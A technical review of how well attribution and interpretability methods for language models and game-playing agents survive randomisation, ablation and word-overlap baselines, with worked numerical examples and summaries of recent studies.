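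In one comparison, the second model had a random classification head, meaning the two layers that turn BERT's output into a class. In the other, the second model had a trained head that had started from different random numbers. The two trained models gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts, so their scores ought to be much more alike than those of a trained model and a scrambled one. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of model and task:

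| Method | Overlap of two trained models | Overlap of trained model and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%. An overlap of 69% means about four in five of the gradient's top tokens stayed in the top quarter after the head was scrambled. So the size of the gradient carries almost no information about how the head reached its decision. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two comparisons. It masks many combinations of tokens and estimates each token's contribution from the changes in the output.

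In an example from Zafar and colleagues, the trained model and the one with the random head both classified a news item about Nokia's falling share price as negative. The gradient method selected the same eight tokens for both models. The comma and the full stop topped both lists, and "down" came third or later. This is one hand-picked case, but it is what input reconstruction would look like in text.

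However, the 69% may reflect what the encoder has learned rather than the surface of the text. The encoder, the large pretrained part below the head, kept its trained weights. A token that strongly affects the encoder's output can affect almost any head placed on top of it, as Binder and colleagues argued for the upper layers of image classifiers. Randomising the encoder as well would separate the two explanations, and Zafar and colleagues suggest randomising pretrained embeddings in future work.

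The results also give little support to the argument that embedding length explains the overlap. Integrated gradients was the only method that multiplied by the input before taking the norm. If length were the main reason for the overlap, integrated gradients should have overlapped more than the plain gradient, but it overlapped less. However, it multiplied by the difference between a token's embedding and that of the "unknown word" token, so the comparison doesn't quite test length itself.

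*More Than Words* (2021) repeated the two comparisons with scores for whole sentences. With SHAP, sentences distinguished a trained model from an untrained one better than single tokens did in 10 of 12 cases. With integrated gradients, they did worse, so scoring larger units does not help with every attribution method.

### Scores when there is nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, removed every reason for a model to prefer one word or position. They made sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and gave each sequence a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences ten times each. Because the labels were random, the models could only guess on new sequences. For each of six attribution methods, the team recorded which token got the highest score and its position. If there were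 no preference for any position, the top token should fall on each of the 20 positions equally often.

On strings of commas and full stops, the plain gradient in ModernBERT assigned far more importance to the first token than to the others. Its positional bias was 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the greatest possible preference), compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking words. Integrated gradients did, however, assign more importance to full stops than to commas. The plain gradient had the strongest positional bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

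In the same experiment, multiplying integrated gradients by the input increased the preference for particular tokens in all six combinations, for example from 0.07 to 0.19 for BERT on sequences of 18 different punctuation marks. We would expect this if the multiplier brings in a property of the embedding. But multiplying the plain gradient by the input reduced the preference in four combinations and raised it in only one. The multiplier clearly affects the preference, but not always in the direction that the argument about length predicts.

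Kamp and colleagues expect these preferences to come from the attribution methods rather than the models. The methods' disagreement about the same models supports this but is not conclusive. A fine-tuned BERT still computes some function of its input, even if it has learned nothing useful, and that function may respond more to the first token. Different methods also measure different things. Finally, the experiment records only the top token, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one.

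The preferences were weaker when the texts contained information the models could use. In a second task, the models almost perfectly recognised texts that describe causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, and the team presented them in all six orders so that no position was more informative than another. BERT's scores were slightly higher for the last sentence. For ModernBERT, the bias on texts with causal statements ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. These figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones because there were only three positions. Some of the top tokens were odd, though. LIME mostly picked causal verbs like "produce" and "influence" for BERT, whereas integrated gradients picked a mixture for ModernBERT that included punctuation and words like "the".

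### First tokens, last tokens and attention sinks

Models that generate text show similar patterns. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 to score every word of several spoken stories by its contribution to predicting the next word. They moved a ten-word window along each story one word at a time, so every word appeared once in each of the ten positions. The effect of a word can therefore be separated from that of its position.

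Position and word class both mattered. The highest-scoring words were mostly at the beginning or end of the window. Averaged over positions, interjections scored highest and prepositions lowest in all three models, and scores varied more for content words, such as nouns, than for function words. Rahimi and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely more on content words. That is plausible, but a score based only on word frequency might produce a similar ranking, since prepositions are among the most frequent words in English and interjections are fairly rare in most writing. Repeating the analysis with random weights, or comparing the scores with a plain frequency count, would help decide between these explanations.

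They also used layer conductance, which traces how much of the attribution passes through each layer. In the last layer, nearly all of it fell on the most recent word, whatever that word was. This positional pattern is correct, because a model of this type predicts the next word from the last position, and what the final layer computes at the other positions cannot affect the prediction. The same would hold for random weights, so the score doesn't show what the model has learned.

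In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) asked which words led the model LLaMA-3.2 to describe a person as "liberal" or "conservative". The length of the plain gradient pointed to "Columbia" for "liberal" and "the South" for "conservative", so in this example the scores did depend on the output explained. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave so much weight to the earliest tokens that "Columbia" hardly stood out.

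To find out why, they looked at the gradients at separate points along the path from the baseline to the text. Near the baseline, where all embeddings are shrunk to about 1% of their size, the gradients were very large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They fell there because trained language models direct much of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Halfway along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to words like "and". The pattern resembled the plain gradient only near the end. The early gradients are probably so large because the normalisation steps scale a tiny vector up to full size and magnify any change to it by the same factor.

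Integrated gradients still uses the model in this case. It correctly adds up derivatives, but many of them describe how the model handles an input that resembles no text. A randomisation test would probably miss this problem. Attention sinks come from training, so scrambling the weights should remove them and change the scores, and the method would pass. A better test would compute scores for two different next words and check whether the early tokens get the same scores for both.

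Token scores can do well in an ablation test without depending on the word being explained. Liu and colleagues designed two scores that are computed without reference to any particular next word, and in most of their tests these did at least as well as scores computed for the correct word. This matches the finding for images that a map can highlight the important parts without containing any information about the class.

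Other evidence suggests that token scores carry a good deal of information about the model. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed gradient times input, summed over the embedding, for 239 language models on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Models from the same family had similar scores. If the scores depended only on the text, they would have been nearly the same for all the models. A classifier that used the scores to decide whether two models were related was right 87% of the time, compared with 72% for one that used the probabilities the models assigned to texts.

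Some of this could also come from surface features. Related models usually share a tokeniser and start from the same embeddings, and both affect the scores even if the layers above contribute nothing. But some models ended up far from their families. Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, which come from different families but both specialise in mathematics, appeared close together on a map of the scores, and shared embeddings can't explain that. The study did not scramble any weights, so it shows that the scores differ between models but not how much of a single explanation a reader can trust.

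### Readable features in a random transformer

The best-known randomisation result for language models concerns sparse autoencoders, which are not attribution methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept the model uses. There are tens of thousands of latents, so a second language model describes each one by summarising what the passages that activate it have in common. In a common test of these descriptions, a language model is given new passages with some tokens marked and must judge from the description whether the latent is active on those tokens.

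Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models, to the same models before training, and to models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In one random version, they kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

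On the largest model, descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, descriptions from the random networks scored lower than those from the trained ones. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how well the autoencoders reconstructed their activations.

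A random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, and this is probably enough to produce latents that are easy to describe accurately, such as "active on the word 'harbour'". To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

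They also explain why random weights leave such structure intact. Suppose an embedding is a mixture of a few active concepts out of many, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and each column of D is the direction of one concept. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. In small simulations, random networks with ReLUs even seemed to make the structure sparser than in the input. They did not determine which effect matters more in a full transformer.

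This resembles input reconstruction in that an apparent insight into the model comes from the input and remains after randomisation destroys everything the model has learned. The closest parallel is the untrained filter whose gradient marks an edge. That gradient is correct, and the autoencoder may likewise be describing the random transformer faithfully, since the transformer does carry the identity of each word. Guided backpropagation differs because the method itself discards the information about the decision. Heap and colleagues blame the average score, which cannot distinguish learned concepts from single words. They do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned concepts in trained models. The paper's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, suggested a broader conclusion.

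Other tests separate trained and random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for autoencoders, found that descriptions scored only slightly higher when the language model was trained, in line with Heap and colleagues. But the trained model did much better on most tests that use labelled data, such as finding latents that predict the topic of a text. The exception was a test of disabling one concept without disturbing others, on which the random model scored higher. A simple classifier reading the model's activations directly was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one. Anyone who reports such an accuracy as evidence of what a model has learned should therefore compare it with the accuracy for a random model rather than with chance.

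Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess that also found a clear advantage for trained models. They suggest that language differs from chess because any one concept, such as "serendipitous", is rare in text, and this sparse structure corresponds to meaning. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. If they are right, random networks are hardest to beat as a baseline on inputs that already have a sparse structure corresponding to meaning.

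*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders whose latents had their directions or activity fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Because the experiment left the language model intact, it cannot show whether the latents depend on what the model has learned.

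## Language models when parts of the context are removed

People often give a language model documents along with a question. Context attribution scores each part of this material, usually each sentence, by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers mostly test these scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. This test, called ablation, does not scramble the model's weights.

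The simplest attribution method does the same thing one sentence at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define this leave-one-out score for sentence sᵢ as

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q the question and C the context. The model has to run once for every sentence, which is slow for long documents. AttriBoT speeds this up, for example by using a smaller model in place of the one under study.

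### Two sentences with the same answer

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened and supplies three sentences:

1. The bridge opened in 1932.
2. Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932.
3. The bridge is painted grey.

The model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 if it has either of the first two sentences, and 0.1 if it has neither.

| Sentences removed | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
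| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 |

Leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero, so the two that contain the answer appear as irrelevant as the one about the colour of the paint. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one sentence, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither of the first two sentences mattered.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random subsets of sentences instead. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the answer's probability from the remaining sentences, and uses the surrogate's weights as scores. Over all eight subsets in the example, the average probability is 0.9 with sentence 1 and 0.5 without it, so its weight is 0.4. Sentence 2 also gets 0.4, and sentence 3 gets 0.

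This is better than three zeros but still an approximation, since the fitted model predicts a probability of 1.1 for the full text. ContextCite avoids impossible values by fitting log(p/(1 − p)) instead of p, but no weighted sum can fully express that either sentence is enough. The method also pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, it needed 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences.

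Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues use two tests. The top-k drop measures how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effects of random removals. It is the rank correlation, across these removals, between the summed scores of the remaining sentences and the answer's actual probability.

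Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured an LDS of 0.83 to 0.97 for ContextCite on Llama 3 8B, depending on the dataset, and 0.76 to 0.88 for AttriBoT. They point out that such tests favour methods built on the same operation. ContextCite learns to predict the effects of random removals, which is what LDS measures. By definition, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly notes that a method that sets features to zero and records the change in the prediction is, in theory, the upper bound in deletion tests that measure the same change.

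### Gradients and attention as shortcuts

Because ablations are expensive, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict their effects from attention weights, which a transformer computes anyway. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights on the earlier tokens. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θₕ for each head h:

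score(sᵢ) = Σₕ θₕ · (attention from head h to sᵢ)

Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, a new example needs no ablations.

AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets. CNN DailyMail involves summarizing news articles, while HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO involve answering questions about supplied texts. On both the top-5 drop and LDS, AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm and the plain average of all heads' attention. It performed about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each example using many ablations. Average attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, it gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

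Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show the size of these gaps in charts. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, give figures for a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, or of all the other tokens, and tracked the probability of the correct next token as the number of selected tokens grew. These are the areas under the resulting curves for questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and for film reviews (IMDb):

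| Method | SQuAD, top tokens removed (lower is better) | SQuAD, only top tokens kept (higher is better) | IMDb, removed | IMDb, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50.64 | 52.39 | 84.44 | 85.93 |
| Gradient | 49.95 | 46.68 | 84.52 | 84.58 |
| Gradient times input | 34.07 | 63.22 | 82.65 | 84.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.92 | 79.53 | 81.29 | 92.41 |
| Average attention | 17.06 | 89.46 | 79.89 | 91.42 |
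| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 17.73 | 92.51 | 69.34 | 99.51 |

On this evidence, the plain gradient is hardly better than chance. The exact gap may differ for the gradient norms in the AT2 study, because there are several ways to reduce a gradient to one number per token. We also can't tell from this result what the gradient does track, because pure noise would score as badly as a bias toward punctuation.

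Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the answer token's logit, so its scores depend on the answer from the start. It passes this vector back through a linearised version of the network and takes the dot product of the result with each token's embedding. Because LTP explains only the answer's logit, it may give high scores to text that raises the logits of competing answers just as much. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses parts of the network that suppress competing answers. The final dot product could also make the scores depend on the embedding's length, as with gradient times input.

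AT2 has a different weakness, which it shares with Eigen-CAM. It can return the same scores for different outputs. In an example from the AT2 paper, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The model would probably attend to text that is relevant to both, and it computes its attention before it produces either word. For a one-token answer, AT2 would therefore return the same scores for "cat" as for "dog". In longer answers, the attention behind later tokens depends on the earlier ones, so the scores could differ.

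### Influence that passes through the reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps repeat information from the prompt, so they cause the same problem as the two sentences about the bridge. Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "She starts with 12 pens" and then "12 − 5 = 7". If someone removes the sentence about the boxes but leaves the reasoning, the model can still answer 7. An attribution from the answer directly to the prompt therefore marks only the sentence about giving pens away.

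One remedy is to include the reasoning in the text being scored. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry did this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and AT2 again beat gradients and average attention. But a high score for "She starts with 12 pens" doesn't show where the 12 came from.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence back through the steps. Their framework, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the sentences generated so far. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Suppose "She starts with 12 pens" gets all its influence from the sentence about the boxes, and the final line gets 0.6 from that step and 0.4 from the sentence about giving pens away. The prompt scores for the answer are then:

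| Prompt sentence | Direct influence only | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens. | 0 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| She gives away 5 pens. | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For longer chains, CAGE collects all the shares in a matrix A and computes

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one intermediate step, and so on.

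Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and one that replaces whole sentences. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured the probability of the original output with two related metrics. On tasks that involved finding or linking facts, CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On arithmetic problems with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, it also did better in all 40, by 16% on average. The gains varied widely, and with Qwen 3 8B, one area under the curve (lower is better) fell from 0.305 to 0.230, while another fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. The 80 comparisons share examples and models, so they are not independent.

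Another of their tests is easier to pass without using the model. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of the arithmetic problems, and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, and its best score was 0.635 out of 1. But a method that scored every sentence equally, including the distractors, would get 1 as long as the distractors did not outnumber the original sentences. In one of the paper's examples, every second sentence is a distractor.

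Walker and Ewetz justify discarding negative scores partly by citing guided backpropagation and LRP as precedents. They also report that CAGE did worse in their tests without this step. But repeated multiplication by non-negative shares made the z⁺-rule's maps for different classes converge. In long chains of reasoning, CAGE could similarly give nearly the same prompt scores to quite different conclusions. This inference from the algebra could be tested by comparing the prompt scores for two conclusions drawn from the same reasoning.

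### Whether word overlap would pass

In the bridge example, checking whether each sentence contains "1932" gives scores of 1, 1 and 0. This ranks the sentences the same way the surrogate model does, and better than leave-one-out does. Removing the top two sentences would lower the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so this word-overlap score would do very well in the ablation test even though it doesn't use the model's weights. Comparing the scores for two different answers would not reveal this either, because the overlap changes with the words of the answer.

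Leave-one-out and ContextCite attributions depend on the model, because both methods measure how its output changes when text is removed. The risk of attributions that don't depend on the model is greater for methods that use less compute and that people accept because they do well on the same tests. A high score on such a test is therefore more convincing if the test includes a baseline that doesn't use the model.

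Two of the studies above include a baseline that does not use the model being explained. It uses a small separate network to turn the answer and each sentence into vectors, then scores each sentence by its cosine similarity to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat this baseline on three datasets with two models. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that AttriBoT was better than the baseline at identifying sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These results suggest that using the model improves attribution, but the baseline compares meanings, not exact words.

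*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured how well word overlap works for a related task, finding the passage that supports a statement. It tested BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, on 1,375 answers about scientific papers. BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 51% to 76% for language models asked to attribute their own citations and 3% for a random choice. The best language model tied with BM25 when the answer and the passage shared many words, and beat it only when they shared few.

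These figures concern whether a passage supports the answer, not whether it caused the answer. A model may misread a passage and take from it an answer that the passage does not support. Overlap also cannot separate support from contradiction. In a collection of scientific claims, the average overlap was 0.064 for evidence that supported the claim and 0.055 for evidence that refuted it.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that an attribution ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the predictions it explained when tokens were deleted, and for 78% when they were inserted. These figures show that beating a random ranking is easy, and a ranking based on word overlap might do about as well.

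Research on training-data attribution, which tries to find the training examples that led to a model's statement, has made this comparison harder. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that BM25 often beat attribution methods in earlier tests because the right examples shared words with the statement. The benchmark consistently corrupted the labels in the training data so that shared words no longer identified the right examples, and attribution methods then did better than BM25. A similar test for context attribution could add the sentence "The tram line closed in 1932" to the text about the bridge. A word-overlap method would rank this sentence alongside those that answer the question.

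Comparing models helps show how much of a score comes from the text alone. On HotpotQA, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that the leave-one-out scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter version. These scores reveal little that is specific to the large model, though they may well be faithful to all three, since any competent reader would use the same sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports much lower agreement across a wider range of models, with a median of 0.451 for deleting sentences and 0.168 for deleting single words. Scores that depended only on the text would agree perfectly, so deletion scores carry some information about the individual model, especially when single words are deleted.

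### When the model already knows the answer

If the model in the bridge example had learned the date in training, it might answer "1932" with a probability of 0.9 even without the first two sentences. Removing any combination of sentences would then leave the answer unchanged, and ContextCite would give all three sentences a score of zero, just as leave-one-out does.

Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six passages, then fine-tuned three language models on the source texts of half the passages. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Scores based on the answer's probability tended to fall after fine-tuning. The methods also could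 not distinguish passages the model had trained on from new ones, as the best method was right 52% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They argue that a passage contributing to a correct answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same fact elsewhere. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to help a reader check the answer. But if they are meant to show what caused the answer, a low score is correct for a passage the model did not need. Fine-tuning may also have changed the rankings for reasons unrelated to the added knowledge. Fine-tuning a control model on unrelated texts would measure the size of this effect.

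Word overlap would get a perfect 1 for consistency here, because fine-tuning does not affect it. So a method can score well on this measure through the same insensitivity that a randomisation test is meant to detect. Trinh and colleagues recognise that stability is not enough, and also test whether the model can answer correctly with only the top passages and whether it fails without them.

### Text unlike the training data

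A model's answer may also change because the altered text is unlike the text it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for half-covered images, and how much it matters for text depends on how the text is removed. ContextCite deletes whole sentences, which usually leaves a normal document. The AT2 paper blocks attention to the removed tokens. Walker and Ewetz overwrite sentences with markers that normally end a text, and Jantsch and colleagues use vectors of zeros. Neither is likely to have appeared in the middle of a passage during training.

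The choice between deleting part of the context and replacing it can reverse the conclusion about whether a method is faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement by retrieved text. Switching from deletion to retrieved text lowered the faithfulness score for Llama 3.1 to 35.1% in Hindi and 37.3% in Chinese, low enough for *ICE* to call the attributions "anti-faithful". For GPT-2 in Hindi, the same change raised the score from 65.4% to 68.8%.

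Jantsch and colleagues checked their use of zeros on internal parts of the model. They compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effects of activation patching, which replaces a head's output with another value and measures the result. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. This supports the scores for the most important heads, but the comparison did not include the scores for words.

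Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the training instead. They consider an attribution faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Common perturbation tests fail the second condition if the model was never trained on text with parts missing.

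Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore masked tokens, so it learns to treat a mask as missing information. A token's score is the change in the answer's logit when the token is replaced with a mask. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The training also included other constraints meant to make the model interpretable, so the gap does not measure the effect of masking alone.

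Masking during training is a sensible answer to the objection, but it may not cover every test. The basic form of this training masks each token independently with a probability t that varies from text to text. If t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the training masks all of a given 20-token sentence in about one text in 21, but in those texts it also masks 95% of the other tokens on average. A document missing only one sentence would still be very unusual in training, unless the training also masked whole passages.

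Using masks like those in training also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. Steerling-8B's input score is still a leave-one-out score, though for single tokens. If the model can get the date from either sentence about the bridge, masking one "1932" at a time will still give both a score near zero.

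## Saliency maps for game-playing agents and other learned policies

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its next action, such as the pixels of a video game to a joystick movement. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns this rule from rewards. The network computes one number for each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest number. Attribution methods can treat these numbers like the logits of an image classifier. They can take the gradient of the chosen action's number, or blur a patch of the screen and measure how much the number changes.

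A game lasts for thousands of frames, and an object can be conspicuous in all of them but matter in only a few. In the submarine game Seaquest, the oxygen gauge is always visible, but a player needs to act on it only when oxygen runs low. People also tend to ask about behaviour that extends over many frames, such as aiming, while a saliency map explains a single output at a single moment.

The agent's output numbers are also ambiguous. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of agent, each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward after an action, and much of that reward may depend on the situation rather than the action. Suppose the Q-values are 50 for "left" and 49 for "right", and covering the displayed score lowers both by 10. A map for "left" will mark the score strongly, although the score doesn't affect the choice between left and right. Subtracting the average Q-value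 over all actions gives the advantage, which is 0.5 for "left" whether or not the score is covered. A term added to every logit of a classifier causes the same problem.

### Turning claims about Atari agents into experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps for game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 drew conclusions from the maps, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus. Forty claims also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

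One of the tested claims did hold up. Maps for a Ms. Pac-Man agent had suggested that it was memorising positions. To test this, the researchers placed an extra pellet next to the agent's usual path, and the agent ignored it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, formed by watching saliency maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used ToyBox, a version of the games that lets experimenters set the position of every object, so the altered screens are ones the game could draw, unlike screens with blurred patches. They made the maps by computing gradients, blurring small regions, or masking whole objects.

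| Game | Claim | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at tunnels through the bricks | Mirror the bricks or shift them sideways | The tunnel's saliency depended on its location |
| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Rewards fell by different amounts, but saliency hardly changed |
| Amidar | The agent looks out for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or farther away | Saliency hardly changed |

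None of the three claims held up as stated, but the maps may still have been faithful. A network need not treat the left and right sides of the screen alike, so the Breakout agent may have learned to aim at tunnels only in certain places, which a faithful map would show.

In the score experiment, the maps were partly right, because the agent did worse when the score display was altered and so was using the score somehow. But saliency was about as strong when the score was frozen as when it jumped at random, even though the two changes harmed the agent's play by different amounts. With object masking, the four correlations between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper calls all but one insignificant, although its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. All four are weak, and some of the correlation may be artificial, because the team set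 saliency to zero once an agent had died.

The enemy experiment best shows why observing ordinary play is not enough. During ordinary play, the blur-based saliency maps gave somewhat higher scores to nearer enemies. The correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, which seems to support the claim. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and between −0.01 and 0.13 for the other four.

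Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments kept each agent's weights fixed, so they do not show whether the maps would look the same for an untrained agent.

### Scrambling an Atari agent

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the randomisation test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that alter parts of the screen and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion Sensitivity covers small squares, and Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles. RISE averages the results of many random masks. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, deletes different combinations of them and fits a linear model to the effects. SARFA measures how much a change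 affects the chosen action relative to the others.

They scrambled the weights from the output layer down and compared the new maps with the originals for 1,000 states of each game. They also compared each original with the negative of the new map and kept the higher similarity, so reversing all the signs did not count as a change.

| Method | Effect of scrambling on the map |
|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, SARFA | Considerable change |
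| Noise Sensitivity | Little change when only the output layer is random |
| Noise Sensitivity, scoring only the chosen action | Much more change |
| LIME | Rankings of pixels change, outlines remain |

Noise Sensitivity performed poorly because of its formula, which combines the changes in all the Q-values:

score = ½ ‖q(I) − q(I′)‖²

Here q(I) is the list of Q-values for the screen I, and I′ is the screen with one circle blurred. Let d be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer. The output layer multiplies d by its weights W, so the score is ½‖Wd‖². If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c, and there are A actions, the average score is ½Ac²‖d‖². On average, then, the output weights affect only the scale of the map, which shows how much blurring each circle changes the last hidden layer.

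Suppose there are two actions and two hidden units. Covering patch 1 lowers the hidden units by (4, 0), and covering patch 2 lowers them by (0, 1). The trained output weights are (1, 1) for the chosen action and (−1, 1) for the other. Scrambling changes these weights to (−0.5, 1.5) and (1, −1).

| Patch | All actions, trained | All actions, scrambled | Chosen action, trained | Chosen action, scrambled |
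|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the original formula, patch 1 dominates both maps. The scores for the chosen action alone show that patch 1 has gone from supporting the action to opposing it. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference in the experiment, which confirms that the formula caused the problem. Atrey and colleagues used Noise Sensitivity for their blurred maps, so we may learn little from those maps about how the agent chose between actions.

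LIME's result is closer to a reconstruction of the input. LIME divides the screen into superpixels without using the network, then gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. The borders therefore stay in place whatever the weights are, and HOG similarity, which compares outlines, remains high. Spearman correlation and SSIM both fell, so the scores inside the borders do depend on the network.

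Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring pixels affected the agent's output. They started from a screen that was entirely black or filled with random noise, uncovered the pixels in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the output rose. These are the results for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Starting from black | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
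| Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Changing only the colour of the squares made a method that had far outperformed random scores do worse than them. Black is close to the background colour in Ms. Pac-Man, so a black square erases the object it covers, whereas a grey square adds something new to the image. A good result in one version of this test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

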